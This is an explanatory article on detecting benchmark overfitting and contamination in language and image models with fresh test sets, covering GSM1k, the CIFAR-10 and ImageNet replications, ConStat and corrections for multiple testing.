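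The early version of the paper hypothesises that examples from GSM8k may make a model more likely to draw on what it has memorised from GSM8k, which could explain the smaller average gap. If so, the two prompts measure different amounts of overfitting, and neither gap is wrong.

DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved only 18.7% of GSM8k with the standard prompt but 76.0% with the alternative. Changing the examples in the prompt is unlikely to quadruple a model's skill at arithmetic. The software marks an answer wrong if it can't parse it in the expected format, so most of the failures under the standard prompt were probably due to formatting.

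Format failures, where the software cannot read a model's answer, can hide overfitting. An equal failure rate on both sets would have shrunk DeepSeek-Math's gap from 6.4 points to about 1.6. The observed gap under the standard prompt was −3.1, so failures may also have been more common on GSM8k, and chance may explain some of the difference. The two significant negative gaps under the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math's and Gemini 1.5 Flash's, disappear under the alternative one.

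Zhang and colleagues checked answer extraction for some of the models by having people read the badly formatted answers, which did not change their findings much. They also varied the number and source of the examples, and the general pattern remained.

Newer models can be just as sensitive to how a question is asked. In the engineering study by Yang and Wang, Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beam designs when the prompt asked for a full set of calculations. On a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible one when asked only whether the design was feasible, including designs it had accepted when giving a full answer. A slight difference in how the public and fresh sets ask for an answer could therefore produce a large gap in scores without any overfitting.

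### Why GSM1k's largest drop fell from 13 points to 8

The early version of the GSM1k paper reported drops of up to 13 points, and people may still quote that figure. The later version reports drops of up to 8 points. The model with the largest drop also changed, from Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL to Yi-6B-Chat.

| Model | Early: public / fresh / gap | Later: public / fresh / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 74.5 / 61.1 / 13.4 | 82.6 / 75.4 / 7.2 |
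| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 85.9 / 76.0 / 9.9 | 87.2 / 84.6 / 2.6 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 78.2 / 68.4 / 9.8 | 78.8 / 74.8 / 4.0 |
| Mistral Small | 79.0 / 71.8 / 7.2 | 79.0 / 76.8 / 2.2 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 40.8 / 33.4 / 7.3 | 43.7 / 35.7 / 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 / 69.0 / 6.2 | 75.2 / 69.0 / 6.2 |

Zhang and colleagues don't say why the headline figure fell, but the most likely reason is a higher limit on response length. The early version used the testing software's default limit of 256 tokens per response. The later version raised it to 1,000 because the team noticed that some models could not finish their reasoning. A response that is cut off usually has no final answer, so the software takes the last number it finds, which is usually wrong.

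The old limit applied to both sets, but it inflated the gap, so it must have cut off more correct solutions on GSM1k. In the later version, Math-Shepherd gained 8 points on GSM8k and 14 on GSM1k. Perhaps it wrote longer solutions to unfamiliar problems, or had learned a compact style for problems like those in GSM8k. Either would be a real difference in how the model handles the two sets, but it appeared in the early gap as a difference in getting the right answer.

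The number of fresh problems also fell between the versions, from 1,250 to 1,205, but this can't explain much of the change. If the team only removed problems, and Math-Shepherd had failed all 45 of them, its GSM1k score would have risen from 61.1% to 63.4%, but it rose to 75.4%.

Mistral Small is harder to explain. Its GSM1k score rose by 5 points, also more than the removed problems could account for, while its GSM8k score stayed the same. GSM8k scores were unchanged for all 12 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral models that the team accessed through the developers' servers and included in both versions. Fresh runs with default settings would almost certainly have changed some of those scores, so the team probably reused them. If the GSM8k scores came from older runs with different settings, the gaps in the later version may be slightly wrong for these models.

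The confidence interval did not reflect this problem. For Math-Shepherd's early gap of 13.4 points, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 9.8 to 17.0, which excludes the later figure of 7.2. The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of items and in the model's answers, but not for a setting that affects the two sets differently.

Time limits can have the same effect as length limits. Yang and Wang report that Gemini 4 Argon rejected three of 20 impossible beams and accepted two. It gave no answer for the other 15, and ten of those runs reached a 45-minute time limit. They count missing answers as failures to reject but also report how many there were. In a fresh-item test, researchers should report this number for each set. If 2% of responses on the public set and 8% on the fresh set are unfinished or unreadable, they should fix the settings and run both sets again before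 interpreting the gap.

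## When the fresh items are harder or easier

Adding items narrows the confidence interval for a gap but doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty between the sets, so a narrow interval can still miss the true amount of overfitting. Suppose a model has no overfitting and would solve 80% of the problems in GSM8k's pool but only 78% of those in the fresh set's pool, because they are slightly harder. With sets the size of GSM8k and GSM1k, the interval would lie entirely above zero about 23% of the time, wrongly suggesting overfitting. With 10,000 items in each set, this would happen about 93% of the time.

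### The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications

By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image recognition models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, dogs and ships. They had compared and tuned their models on the same 10,000 test images throughout, so overfitting seemed likely. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 models on about 2,000 new images.

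CIFAR-10's creators picked its images from a much larger collection, which files each picture under a search keyword. To match the original test set, the team building the new one found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and drew new pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching keywords matters because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set of ordinary airliners would have been a different test. One researcher chose candidate images using the original instructions, and a second reviewed them. The team ran no models on the images until the set was complete.

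Every model was less accurate on the new images. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of deep networks, and by more for some older methods. One ResNet, a widely used type of network, fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 9.9 points for that drop, so sampling noise alone is very unlikely to explain it.

But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points to 8. The newest models followed the longest period of tuning on the old test images. If tuning had caused the drop, their lead should have shrunk.

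In the 2019 ImageNet replication, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking was again almost the same. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 additional points on the new ones, and with 1.7 points in an updated CIFAR-10 comparison. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drops to slightly harder images. As evidence, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images from their candidate pool.

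The ranking and the slope are weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem. The ranking would also have stayed the same if all the models had overfitted by the same amount. Harder images alone produce a slope above 1, because the added difficulty takes fewer points off a strong model's score. Suppose the new images divide every model's odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 2.5. A score of 93.5% then becomes 85.2%, and a score of 97.1% becomes 93.0%. These match the observed results for the ResNet and for the best CIFAR-10 model.

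On ImageNet, the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 1.7 for AlexNet, an early deep network, and 1.9 for the model with the best original score. The newer model's odds fell slightly more, as we would expect if it had overfit more. But harder images may not affect every model's odds equally, so this is only weak evidence of overfitting.

### How matching on a noisy measure makes a set harder

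Recht and colleagues tried to make the new ImageNet images as easy as the old ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy on the new images to the method Recht's team used to match difficulty.

The measure of difficulty was selection frequency, the share of annotators who pick an image when asked which pictures show a given object. ImageNet's creators had kept only images that most annotators picked. For the replication, about ten annotators judged each candidate image from the photo site Flickr and each image in a sample of the originals. The team then chose ten new images per class to match the original distribution of selection frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.

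A score from ten annotators is only a rough estimate of the score a large crowd would give. The error is as likely to be upwards as downwards for any one image, but not among images chosen for their score. Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples than ImageNet's images, so a candidate that scored 0.75 was more likely to be overrated than underrated. An original ImageNet image with the same score was more likely to be underrated. New images matched to the originals by score would therefore have scored lower, on average, with a large crowd.

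Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. The fair coins that were kept match the trick coins on the recorded flips, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips. Nobody could discover this from the recorded flips, because those flips were used to choose the coins.

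A simple model gives the size of the bias. Let the true frequencies in the candidate pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and those of the original set a beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and β, which is shifted upwards. If n annotators judge each image, the new set is a mixture:

share distributed like the original set = n / (n + α + β)

share distributed like the candidate pool = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

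When α and β are both 2 and there are ten annotators, 29% of the new set is no better than the unfiltered pool. The share falls to 9% with 40 annotators and reaches zero only with unlimited annotators.

To test the explanation, the team had 40 new annotators judge each image. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, which made the new images look clearly harder than the old ones instead of slightly easier. Both averages rose, probably because the team paid annotators more and screened them.

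Because of those changes, Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the original annotations. When they repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause. When they used some annotations for matching and the rest for checking, the matching annotations overstated the true average frequency by 2 to 3 points.

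They then estimated how large the drop would be if the two sets had the same true frequencies. Each row of the table removes more of the bias than the row above it.

| Method | Average drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweight the new images using the 40 annotators' scores | 5.7 points |
| Add a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Model the true frequencies directly | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

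The second row still has some bias, because even 40 annotators leave some noise. The jackknife recalculates the estimate with one annotator left out at a time and uses the change to extrapolate to unlimited annotators. The last method fits a distribution of true frequencies that would produce the observed scores, and a curve for how accuracy depends on true frequency. It relies on the choice of curves, but the result was stable when the team varied them.

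About 70% of the original drop therefore came from selection. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, but they could also have other causes. Some annotators click more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. The old images had also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only the second. After the correction, the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the newer models' larger gains on new images are no longer clear evidence against overfitting.

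The original ±1.0-point interval was correct for the measured drop, but that drop was more than three times the corrected drop. Developers of language model tests can make the same mistake if they estimate each candidate item's difficulty from a few solvers and then select items to match the public set. They should measure difficulty again with new solvers after selection.

### GSM1k's difficulty checks

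Matching the size of the answers, the last step in building GSM1k, can't cause the bias that affected ImageNet, because an answer is an exact number. The match on solution steps was rougher, because Zhang and colleagues estimated each GSM8k problem's steps by counting calculator tags in its written solution, and not all solutions used the tags consistently. If the count missed some steps, GSM8k problems have more steps than estimated, and GSM1k is slightly easier than intended.

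In the most direct of Zhang and colleagues' three checks on the finished set, 14 people who had not written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sets are comparable, that GSM1k is perhaps slightly easier, and that difficulty probably does not explain the large drops.

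The difference is 0.29 problems. If different people solved the two sets, its standard error is

√( 0.93²/14 + 1.11²/14 ) = 0.39

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +1.1 problems. People might therefore solve anywhere from 12% fewer GSM1k problems to 27% more in the same time. The paper does not make clear whether the same 14 people did both sets. If they did, the interval would be narrower, but practice might have helped them on the second set.

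Even the lower end of that interval would matter for a gap of a few points. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 78% solves 2.5% fewer problems. If the same mismatch reduced people's output by 2.5%, detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 1,600 solvers per set. The check also measured speed more than accuracy, and a long but simple problem slows a person down without necessarily causing a model to fail.

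The second check was whether people could tell the problems apart. Nineteen people saw sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and received a reward for picking the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing. The difference has a p-value of 0.11, and even at the upper end of the 95% interval, people would have recognised only about 5% of the problems without guessing. This is good evidence that the sets look alike, but much weaker evidence that they are equally difficult, because a problem can be harder without looking out of place.

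For the third check, the team ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k. Neither model's score differed much between the two sets. But these models can solve very few of the problems, and a model that solves 2% of the public set can't lose more than 2 percentage points on a harder one.

So the checks rule out a large mismatch in difficulty, but not one of a few points in either direction. A reader can allow for this by treating the mismatch as an additional random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of Yi-6B-Chat's 8.0-point gap rises from 1.9 to 2.8 points and its z-score falls from 4.1 to 2.9. For Phi-2's 6.3-point gap, the z-score falls from 3.2 to 2.2. Both the 2-point figure and the assumption of no mismatch are guesses.

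### Comparing a model's gap with the gaps of other models

A better remedy is to measure the mismatch with reference models, which researchers believe have not overfitted. Any gap these models show must come from difficulty mismatch or chance. Subtracting a reference model's gap from the gap of the model under test, the target, gives:

difference of gaps = (target's overfitting − reference's overfitting) + (target's d − reference's d) + chance error

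If the fresh items are equally hard for both models, the mismatch d cancels. Some of the chance error cancels too, because both models answer the same items. Let v₁ be the variance, over the public items, of the difference between the two models' results on an item, and v₂ the same for the fresh items. Then:

variance of the difference of gaps = v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂

If two models each solve 80% of the items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. This equals the variance for one model, so the standard error on GSM8k and GSM1k is 1.6 points, the same as for a single gap. Comparing the target with the average of ten such reference models lowers the standard error to 1.2 points and the minimum detectable difference from 4.5 points to 3.3.

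With only total scores, the cautious choice is to assume no correlation and add the variances of the two gaps.

The fresh items also affect some reference models' scores more than others'. If the true gaps of k reference models vary with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the estimate increases by τ²(1 + 1/k). With ten reference models and a τ of 1 point, the standard error in the last example rises from 1.2 points back to 1.6.

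The published GSM1k scores allow a rough comparison of two models with similar GSM8k scores. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL scores 82.6% on GSM8k and has a gap of 7.2 points, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 79.7% and has a gap of −3.8 points. The gaps differ by 11.0 points, with a standard error of at most about 2.2 if the two models tend to succeed on the same problems. A general rise in difficulty can't explain this difference, because it would have affected both models about equally. The difference is still 7.3 points under the alternative prompt. However, picking two models from opposite ends of the table exaggerates the difference.

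Comparing models with similar public scores is important because the same increase in difficulty lowers high scores less. If fresh items divide the odds of a right answer by 1.25, a model at 50% loses 5.6 points, a model at 80% loses 3.8 and a model at 95% loses 1.2. GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points is therefore weak evidence of how hard GSM1k is for Yi-6B-Chat, which solves fewer than half the problems. Slightly harder fresh items could also produce part of GSM1k's overall pattern, in which gaps appear mainly in models below the frontier.

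### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turn this comparison into a general test that works for targets at any level of skill. They define contamination by its effect: a model is contaminated if it does better on the public set than its score on a similar set predicts, judging by other models. This is close to overfitting as defined here, but relative to the reference models. The procedure is:

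1. Choose about 20 varied reference models from well-known developers, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Score all of them on the public set and the fresh set.
3. Rank the scores on each set separately. Pair the lowest fresh score with the lowest public score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
4. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. It converts a fresh score into the public score that an ordinary model of the same rank would get.
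5. Use the curve to predict the target's public score, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.
6. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the items and of the reference models to get a p-value and a lower limit for the difference.

In one illustration, a target scores 72% on the public set and 60% on the fresh set, a gap of 12 points. But the fresh set is much easier, and the curve predicts that a target scoring 60% on it would score only 37% on the public set. The estimated contamination is the difference between 72% and 37%, or 35 points.

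Resampling the reference models matters because the curve depends on which models the researcher chose. If they all come from a few developers with similar methods, a different choice might give a noticeably different prediction. Resampling only the items ignores this source of uncertainty.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked each part of the design by simulating five situations 1,000 times each. The target was always uncontaminated, so a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of runs. ConStat did so in all five situations, while each simpler test failed in at least one.

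| Simpler test | Where it failed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw scores | Sets of different difficulty | Counts the mismatch as contamination |
| Compare how many standard deviations the target is from the reference average on each set | Curved relation between the two scores | Corrects only for a straight-line relation |
| Fit the curve to each model's own two scores, without ranking | Noisy reference models | Noise in the fresh scores distorts the curve |
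| Resample only the items | Noisy, widely spread reference models | Gives p-values too close to 0 or 1 |
| Leave out the random guesser | Five reference models and a curved relation | Curve follows a few nearby points too closely |

They also tested ConStat on models they had deliberately contaminated by training on half of a benchmark. The accuracy difference between the two halves gave the true effect. With new items as the fresh set, ConStat detected 98% of the 61 contaminated models, and its estimates followed the true effects closely (an r² of 0.94). But many of those effects were very large, up to about 80 points. The one GSM8k model it missed had a true effect of 6.5 points, about the size of the larger gaps on GSM1k.

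ConStat's low precision on real models explains the miss. Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 8.3 points higher on GSM8k than predicted, with a 95% lower confidence limit of 4.5 points. This implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test would usually miss an effect of 3 or 4 points.

ConStat's results partly agree with GSM1k's, even though its fresh problems came from GPT-4 Turbo rather than people. For Yi-34B, ConStat estimated an effect of about 4 points on GSM8k with a p-value of 0.06, and the model's chat version has a 3.5-point gap on GSM1k. For Phi-2, which has a significant gap on GSM1k, ConStat found no significant contamination with new problems. Low power could explain the difference, or one fresh set may suit Phi-2 better than the other.

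Reference models can correct for a mismatch between the test sets only if it affects them and the target model in the same way. Dekoninck and colleagues also used MathQA, a different arithmetic test, as the comparison set for GSM8k, and this made Phi-2 appear to have 36 points of contamination. They suspect the difference in format was the cause. Models can reason in writing on GSM8k, which Phi-2's training emphasised, but their multiple-choice version of MathQA required an immediate answer.

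### When the reference models are overfitted too

The main objection to this approach is that the reference models may also have overfitted, since GSM8k has been online since 2021. If the reference models have 3 points of overfitting on average and the target has 5, the comparison gives 2. This error makes the test conservative, because overfitted reference models raise the predicted public score, which makes the test less likely to flag a target that has not overfitted.

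Dekoninck and colleagues partly address this by testing each reference model against the others. They removed Mistral-7B-v0.1 after its result on GSM8k. They think Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-Instruct-70B are probably contaminated on several benchmarks, but kept both because removing them might have produced more false positives. This check can find a reference model that stands out from the others, but not overfitting that all the reference models share.

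They add that relative scores are enough for choosing between models or comparing training methods. That is right, but a relative score can't show how much of an 80% result on GSM8k would carry over to new problems.

Older models are safer references because their training data predates the test, but they are often too weak to reveal a difference in difficulty. People can also serve as references, as the 14 solvers of GSM1k in effect did. They could not plausibly have overfit to GSM8k, but their results were far too noisy. A researcher with enough computing power can instead train a clean model about as strong as the target, although this is practical only for small targets.

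### When training raises the fresh score too

Fresh items can hide overfitting if they are rewritten public items or accidental near-duplicates, which differ from a public item in wording but not in content. If a fifth of the fresh items are near-duplicates and the model keeps its full advantage on them, 6 points of overfitting produce an average gap of only 4.8 points.

The contaminated models in the ConStat study show how complete the effect can be. Dekoninck and colleagues trained some models on GSM8k's exact test problems and others on rephrased versions. For comparison, they used a separate rewording of the same problems and a set of entirely new problems. The table gives the results for their default training settings, in percentage points.

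| Model | Trained on | True effect | Estimate from reworded problems | Estimate from new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Instruct-7B | Exact problems | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama-2-Instruct-7B | Rephrased problems | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Phi-2 | Exact problems | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2 | Rephrased problems | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |

After training on rephrased problems, both models appeared uncontaminated on the reworded set, although one had a true effect of 50 points. When the models were trained on the exact problems, the reworded set still revealed only about half of the effect or less. Rephrased copies are a realistic form of contamination because people discuss and adapt test problems online. A developer who searches the training data for exact matches will not find these copies.

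GSM1k is much less exposed to this problem because its writers were told not to paraphrase the GSM8k examples they saw. Some of its problems may still closely resemble GSM8k problems, since short word problems about topics like shopping can vary only so much. Any such resemblance would make the published gaps slightly too small.

Developers can search for near-duplicates and remove them. For the new CIFAR-10 set, Recht and colleagues compared each new image with the ten most similar existing images and discarded it if it was a near-copy of a training or test image. If the public test set still contains near-copies of its training images, removing them only from the new set can make the new set slightly harder than the public one.

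Training on a test's format raises scores on both the original and the fresh items. A developer can generate thousands of word problems in GSM8k's style, none of them copied, and use them to teach a model the typical length, structure and answer format. The model then improves on GSM8k and on any fresh set that imitates it well. By the definition used here, this improvement is skill, not overfitting. It may still carry over poorly to arithmetic in other settings, which a matched fresh set can't detect.

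Three 7-billion-parameter models that led a public leaderboard in May 2024 may be an example. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ConStat's estimates were all within about half a point of zero when it used new questions of the same kind. When it used SciQ, a different science test, they were about 22 points. Some of that difference may come from the change of test, as with Phi-2 and MathQA. But the leaderboard ranked thousands of models, and developers often chose model settings by benchmark score, so Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that selection favoured models suited to the tests.

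## Testing many models at once

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models on GSM1k, and most people quote the largest drop, 8 points. The largest of many measured gaps usually overstates the true gap, because it is often the largest partly by chance. Suppose that none of the 63 models had overfitted, that both test sets were equally hard and that the models' errors were independent. Every gap would then be due to chance, but the largest would still average about 2.3 standard errors above zero. The typical standard error on GSM1k is about 1.65 points, so the largest drop would average nearly 4 points without any overfitting. With ten models, the largest gap would average 1.5 standard errors.

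*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same bias on leaderboards, known as the winner's curse after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Among equally good models, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

Choosing which models to test can also introduce the bias. Zhang and colleagues included several lesser-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and many did much worse on GSM1k. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. That may be right, but selection alone would probably have caused some drop. If someone picks the best of 100 equally skilled models by GSM8k score, the winner's score is about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, or 2.8 points for models that solve 80% of the problems, assuming independent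 errors. Its score on the fresh set doesn't have this upward bias, so a gap appears. The excess counts as overfitting if a developer chose between versions of a model this way, but if the model was picked from a leaderboard, the excess is little evidence of how the developer trained it.

In the GSM1k paper, the most extreme gaps under the standard prompt move towards the middle under the alternative prompt. The ten models with the largest gaps average 6.2 points under the standard prompt and 3.9 under the alternative. The 11 models with negative gaps under the standard prompt average −1.3 points there and +0.4 under the alternative. Some of this movement comes from real prompt effects and format failures. But both prompts use the same problems, so luck in the choice of problems still affects the second set of gaps, and a new set of problems might well bring the extremes closer together.

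### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

With 63 independent tests at the 5% level and no true gaps, a researcher can expect about three false alarms. The chance of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, is 96%. The false discovery rate, a more lenient measure, is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 63 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/63, or 0.00079, to count as significant, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.36.

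Holm's procedure controls the same rate and never finds fewer significant results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) sets out the rule. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compare the one at rank k with

0.05 / (m − k + 1)

Stop at the first p-value above its limit. That result and all later ones are not significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It compares the p-value at rank k with

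0.05 × k / m

and finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit. Every result up to that rank is significant, including any that missed its own limit on the way.

The table applies all three to the standard-prompt results, with two-sided p-values calculated from the printed z-scores.

| Rank | Model | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
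| 1 | Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 0.000007 | 0.00079 | 0.00079 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | Yi-6B-Chat | 0.00004 | 0.00079 | 0.00081 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.00041 | 0.00079 | 0.00082 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | Command | 0.00085 | 0.00079 | 0.00083 | 0.0032 |
| 11 | Llama-3-8B | 0.0063 | 0.00079 | 0.00094 | 0.0087 |
| 12 | Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2 | 0.0114 | 0.00079 | 0.00096 | 0.0095 |
| 13 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.0122 | 0.00079 | 0.00098 | 0.0103 |

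Without correction, 17 positive gaps are significant. Three remain significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, with Command narrowly missing Holm's threshold, and 11 remain after Benjamini-Hochberg. The 11 include Math-Shepherd, which is built on a Mistral model, but none of Mistral's own models. The choice of test still matters after correction, since one-sided p-values raise the counts to 6 with Bonferroni or Holm and 14 with Benjamini-Hochberg.

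The two largest gaps are therefore too large to be explained by selecting the extremes of 63 chance results, though their size is probably exaggerated. The third largest, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is less secure because it is not significant under the alternative prompt.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. For a model at 80% accuracy on GSM1k, a Bonferroni correction for 63 tests raises the minimum detectable gap from 4.5 points to 6.7. Detecting a 4.5-point gap after correction would take about 2.2 times as many items in both sets. For a survey meant to find suspicious models for further study, Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice, since one false lead among 11 does little harm. An accusation against a particular developer calls for the stricter standard. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) bases its conclusions on Holm and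 uses Benjamini-Hochberg only to check whether they depend on the stricter correction.

### Which tests belong together

The results of all three procedures depend on how many tests the researcher counts. After Holm's correction, three of the six Phi models are significant if only those six are tested, but none are if all 63 models in the table are tested. Both analyses are legitimate, provided that a researcher who tests only the Phi models chose them before seeing the results.

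*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of models' tendency to give in to users, reports one result whose significance depends on how the tests are grouped. It argues for counting each main hypothesis once and excluding replications, because counting them would penalize researchers for repeating a test. The same question arises for GSM1k's two prompts. If the results from both prompts count as 126 tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's standard-prompt gap just misses significance under Holm's correction. Treating the second prompt as a replication seems more sensible, provided that nobody chooses which prompt to report by the size of its gap.

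Chandrahas points out that the correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the write-up. In a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, he corrects for all 36 possible pairs, even though only the eight neighbouring pairs are of interest. Three of the eight differences are not significant. A reader of a fresh-item study may not know how many comparisons to correct for, because a paper that reports four models may have tested forty.

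### What the negative gaps show

Overfitting can't produce a negative gap, so the 11 negative gaps roughly show how much other factors move the scores. The lowest is Gemini 1.5 Flash's −3.8 points, with a z-score of −2.5. Among 63 independent models with no true gap, the lowest z-score would be −2.5 or less about a third of the time, so the negative gaps are about what the standard errors predict. If chance were equally likely to push gaps up or down, it could also explain positive gaps of around 4 points, but it is unlikely to explain one of 8 points with a z-score of 4.1.

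The negative gaps don't fully measure the noise. If many models overfit somewhat, chance has to outweigh that overfitting before their gaps turn negative, so the negative gaps understate the noise. Harder fresh items would also make them understate it, and easier ones would make them overstate it. Test settings probably caused part of the two significant negative gaps, and could inflate positive gaps just as easily.

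Zhang and colleagues note that the Claude models in particular tend to do better on GSM1k, and say this fits their finding that GSM1k is slightly easier. The evidence for that is weak because the four Claude models have an average gap of −0.8 points, with a standard error of at least 0.8.

### Errors that all the models share

Every model answered the same 2,524 problems, so the 63 gaps are not independent measurements. If the sampled GSM1k problems happened to be hard, most models lost points. When two models have similar accuracy and their results on individual items correlate at r, the chance errors in their gaps also correlate at about r.

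*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often two image recognition models, out of a set of 66, were both right or both wrong on an ImageNet picture. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For models of equal accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation seems to be similar for language models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needs 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, which implies a correlation of a little over 0.5.

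The average correlation on GSM1k is probably lower, because the models' accuracy ranges from nearly 0% to 93%. According to a formula that Kotawala gives, the correlation between a model that solves 20% of the items and one that solves 90% can't exceed about 0.17.

Shared errors matter most for averages over many models. If k gaps each have a standard error of SE and a correlation of r, then

standard error of the average = SE × √( (1 + (k − 1)r) / k )

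Models tested on the same items have correlated errors, which produce a design effect like the one for correlated items. The average gap on GSM1k is 2.1 points. If the models' errors were independent, its standard error would be 0.2 points and the gap would be clearly significant. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.95 points and the z-score is 2.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.2 points and the gap is no longer significant. Adding more models would barely reduce the standard error, because only more items can reduce the error the models share.

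Counting positive gaps is even more misleading. In GSM1k, 52 of the 63 gaps are positive. Suppose there are no true gaps. If the errors were independent, a count that high would occur less than once in a million tries. If they had a correlation of 0.5, each error would be equivalent to a draw specific to that model minus a draw shared by all models, with both from the same distribution. A gap would be positive when the model's own draw was larger than the shared one. The number of positive gaps would then depend only on where the shared draw ranked among all 64 draws, and every rank is equally likely. So 52 or more positive gaps would occur 12 times in 64, or 19% of the time.

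Correlation partly helps with false alarms. In a simulation with four equally good models answering the same questions, Mandujano Reyes found at least one significant difference among the six pairs 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests. Bonferroni reduced this to about 4%. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid whatever the correlation, while Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed only for independent tests and some kinds of correlation. In a table like GSM1k's, the expected number of uncorrected false alarms stays at about three, but most draws of items would produce few or none, and an unlucky draw would produce many, nearly all in the same direction.

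### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions provided a much larger test of this kind before GSM1k existed. Entrants submit predictions for a whole test set, but until the competition ends they see their score on only one part of it, the public part. The score on the rest, the private part, determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, so that the private part served as the fresh set. Kaggle usually splits the items at random, so there is normally no difficulty mismatch between the two parts.

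They found little overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average gaps lay between −2 and +2 points and were spread evenly around zero. The five competitions with larger average gaps all had an obvious flaw. One did not split its data at random. Three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, and the organisers had not split them at random either.

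For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the same items would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In most of the four largest competitions, far more of these p-values were small than chance would give, especially among the top 10% of submissions. They give two reasons to interpret the p-values cautiously. Many entrants use the same software libraries, so their submissions make similar mistakes and get similar p-values, and a single unlucky split can produce thousands of small p-values that look like separate findings. Also, with test sets of 200,000 items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Among the top submissions in those competitions, the gaps were about 1 point at most.

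Mania and colleagues suggest that the similarity of models also explains why such heavy reuse caused so little overfitting. Among ten thousand nearly identical models, one is far less likely to score well above its true accuracy by chance than among ten thousand different ones. By Bonferroni's reasoning, their 50,000 ImageNet test images were enough to score about 257,000 models, all within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy, with 95% probability. Accounting for similarity raised the number of models about fourfold.

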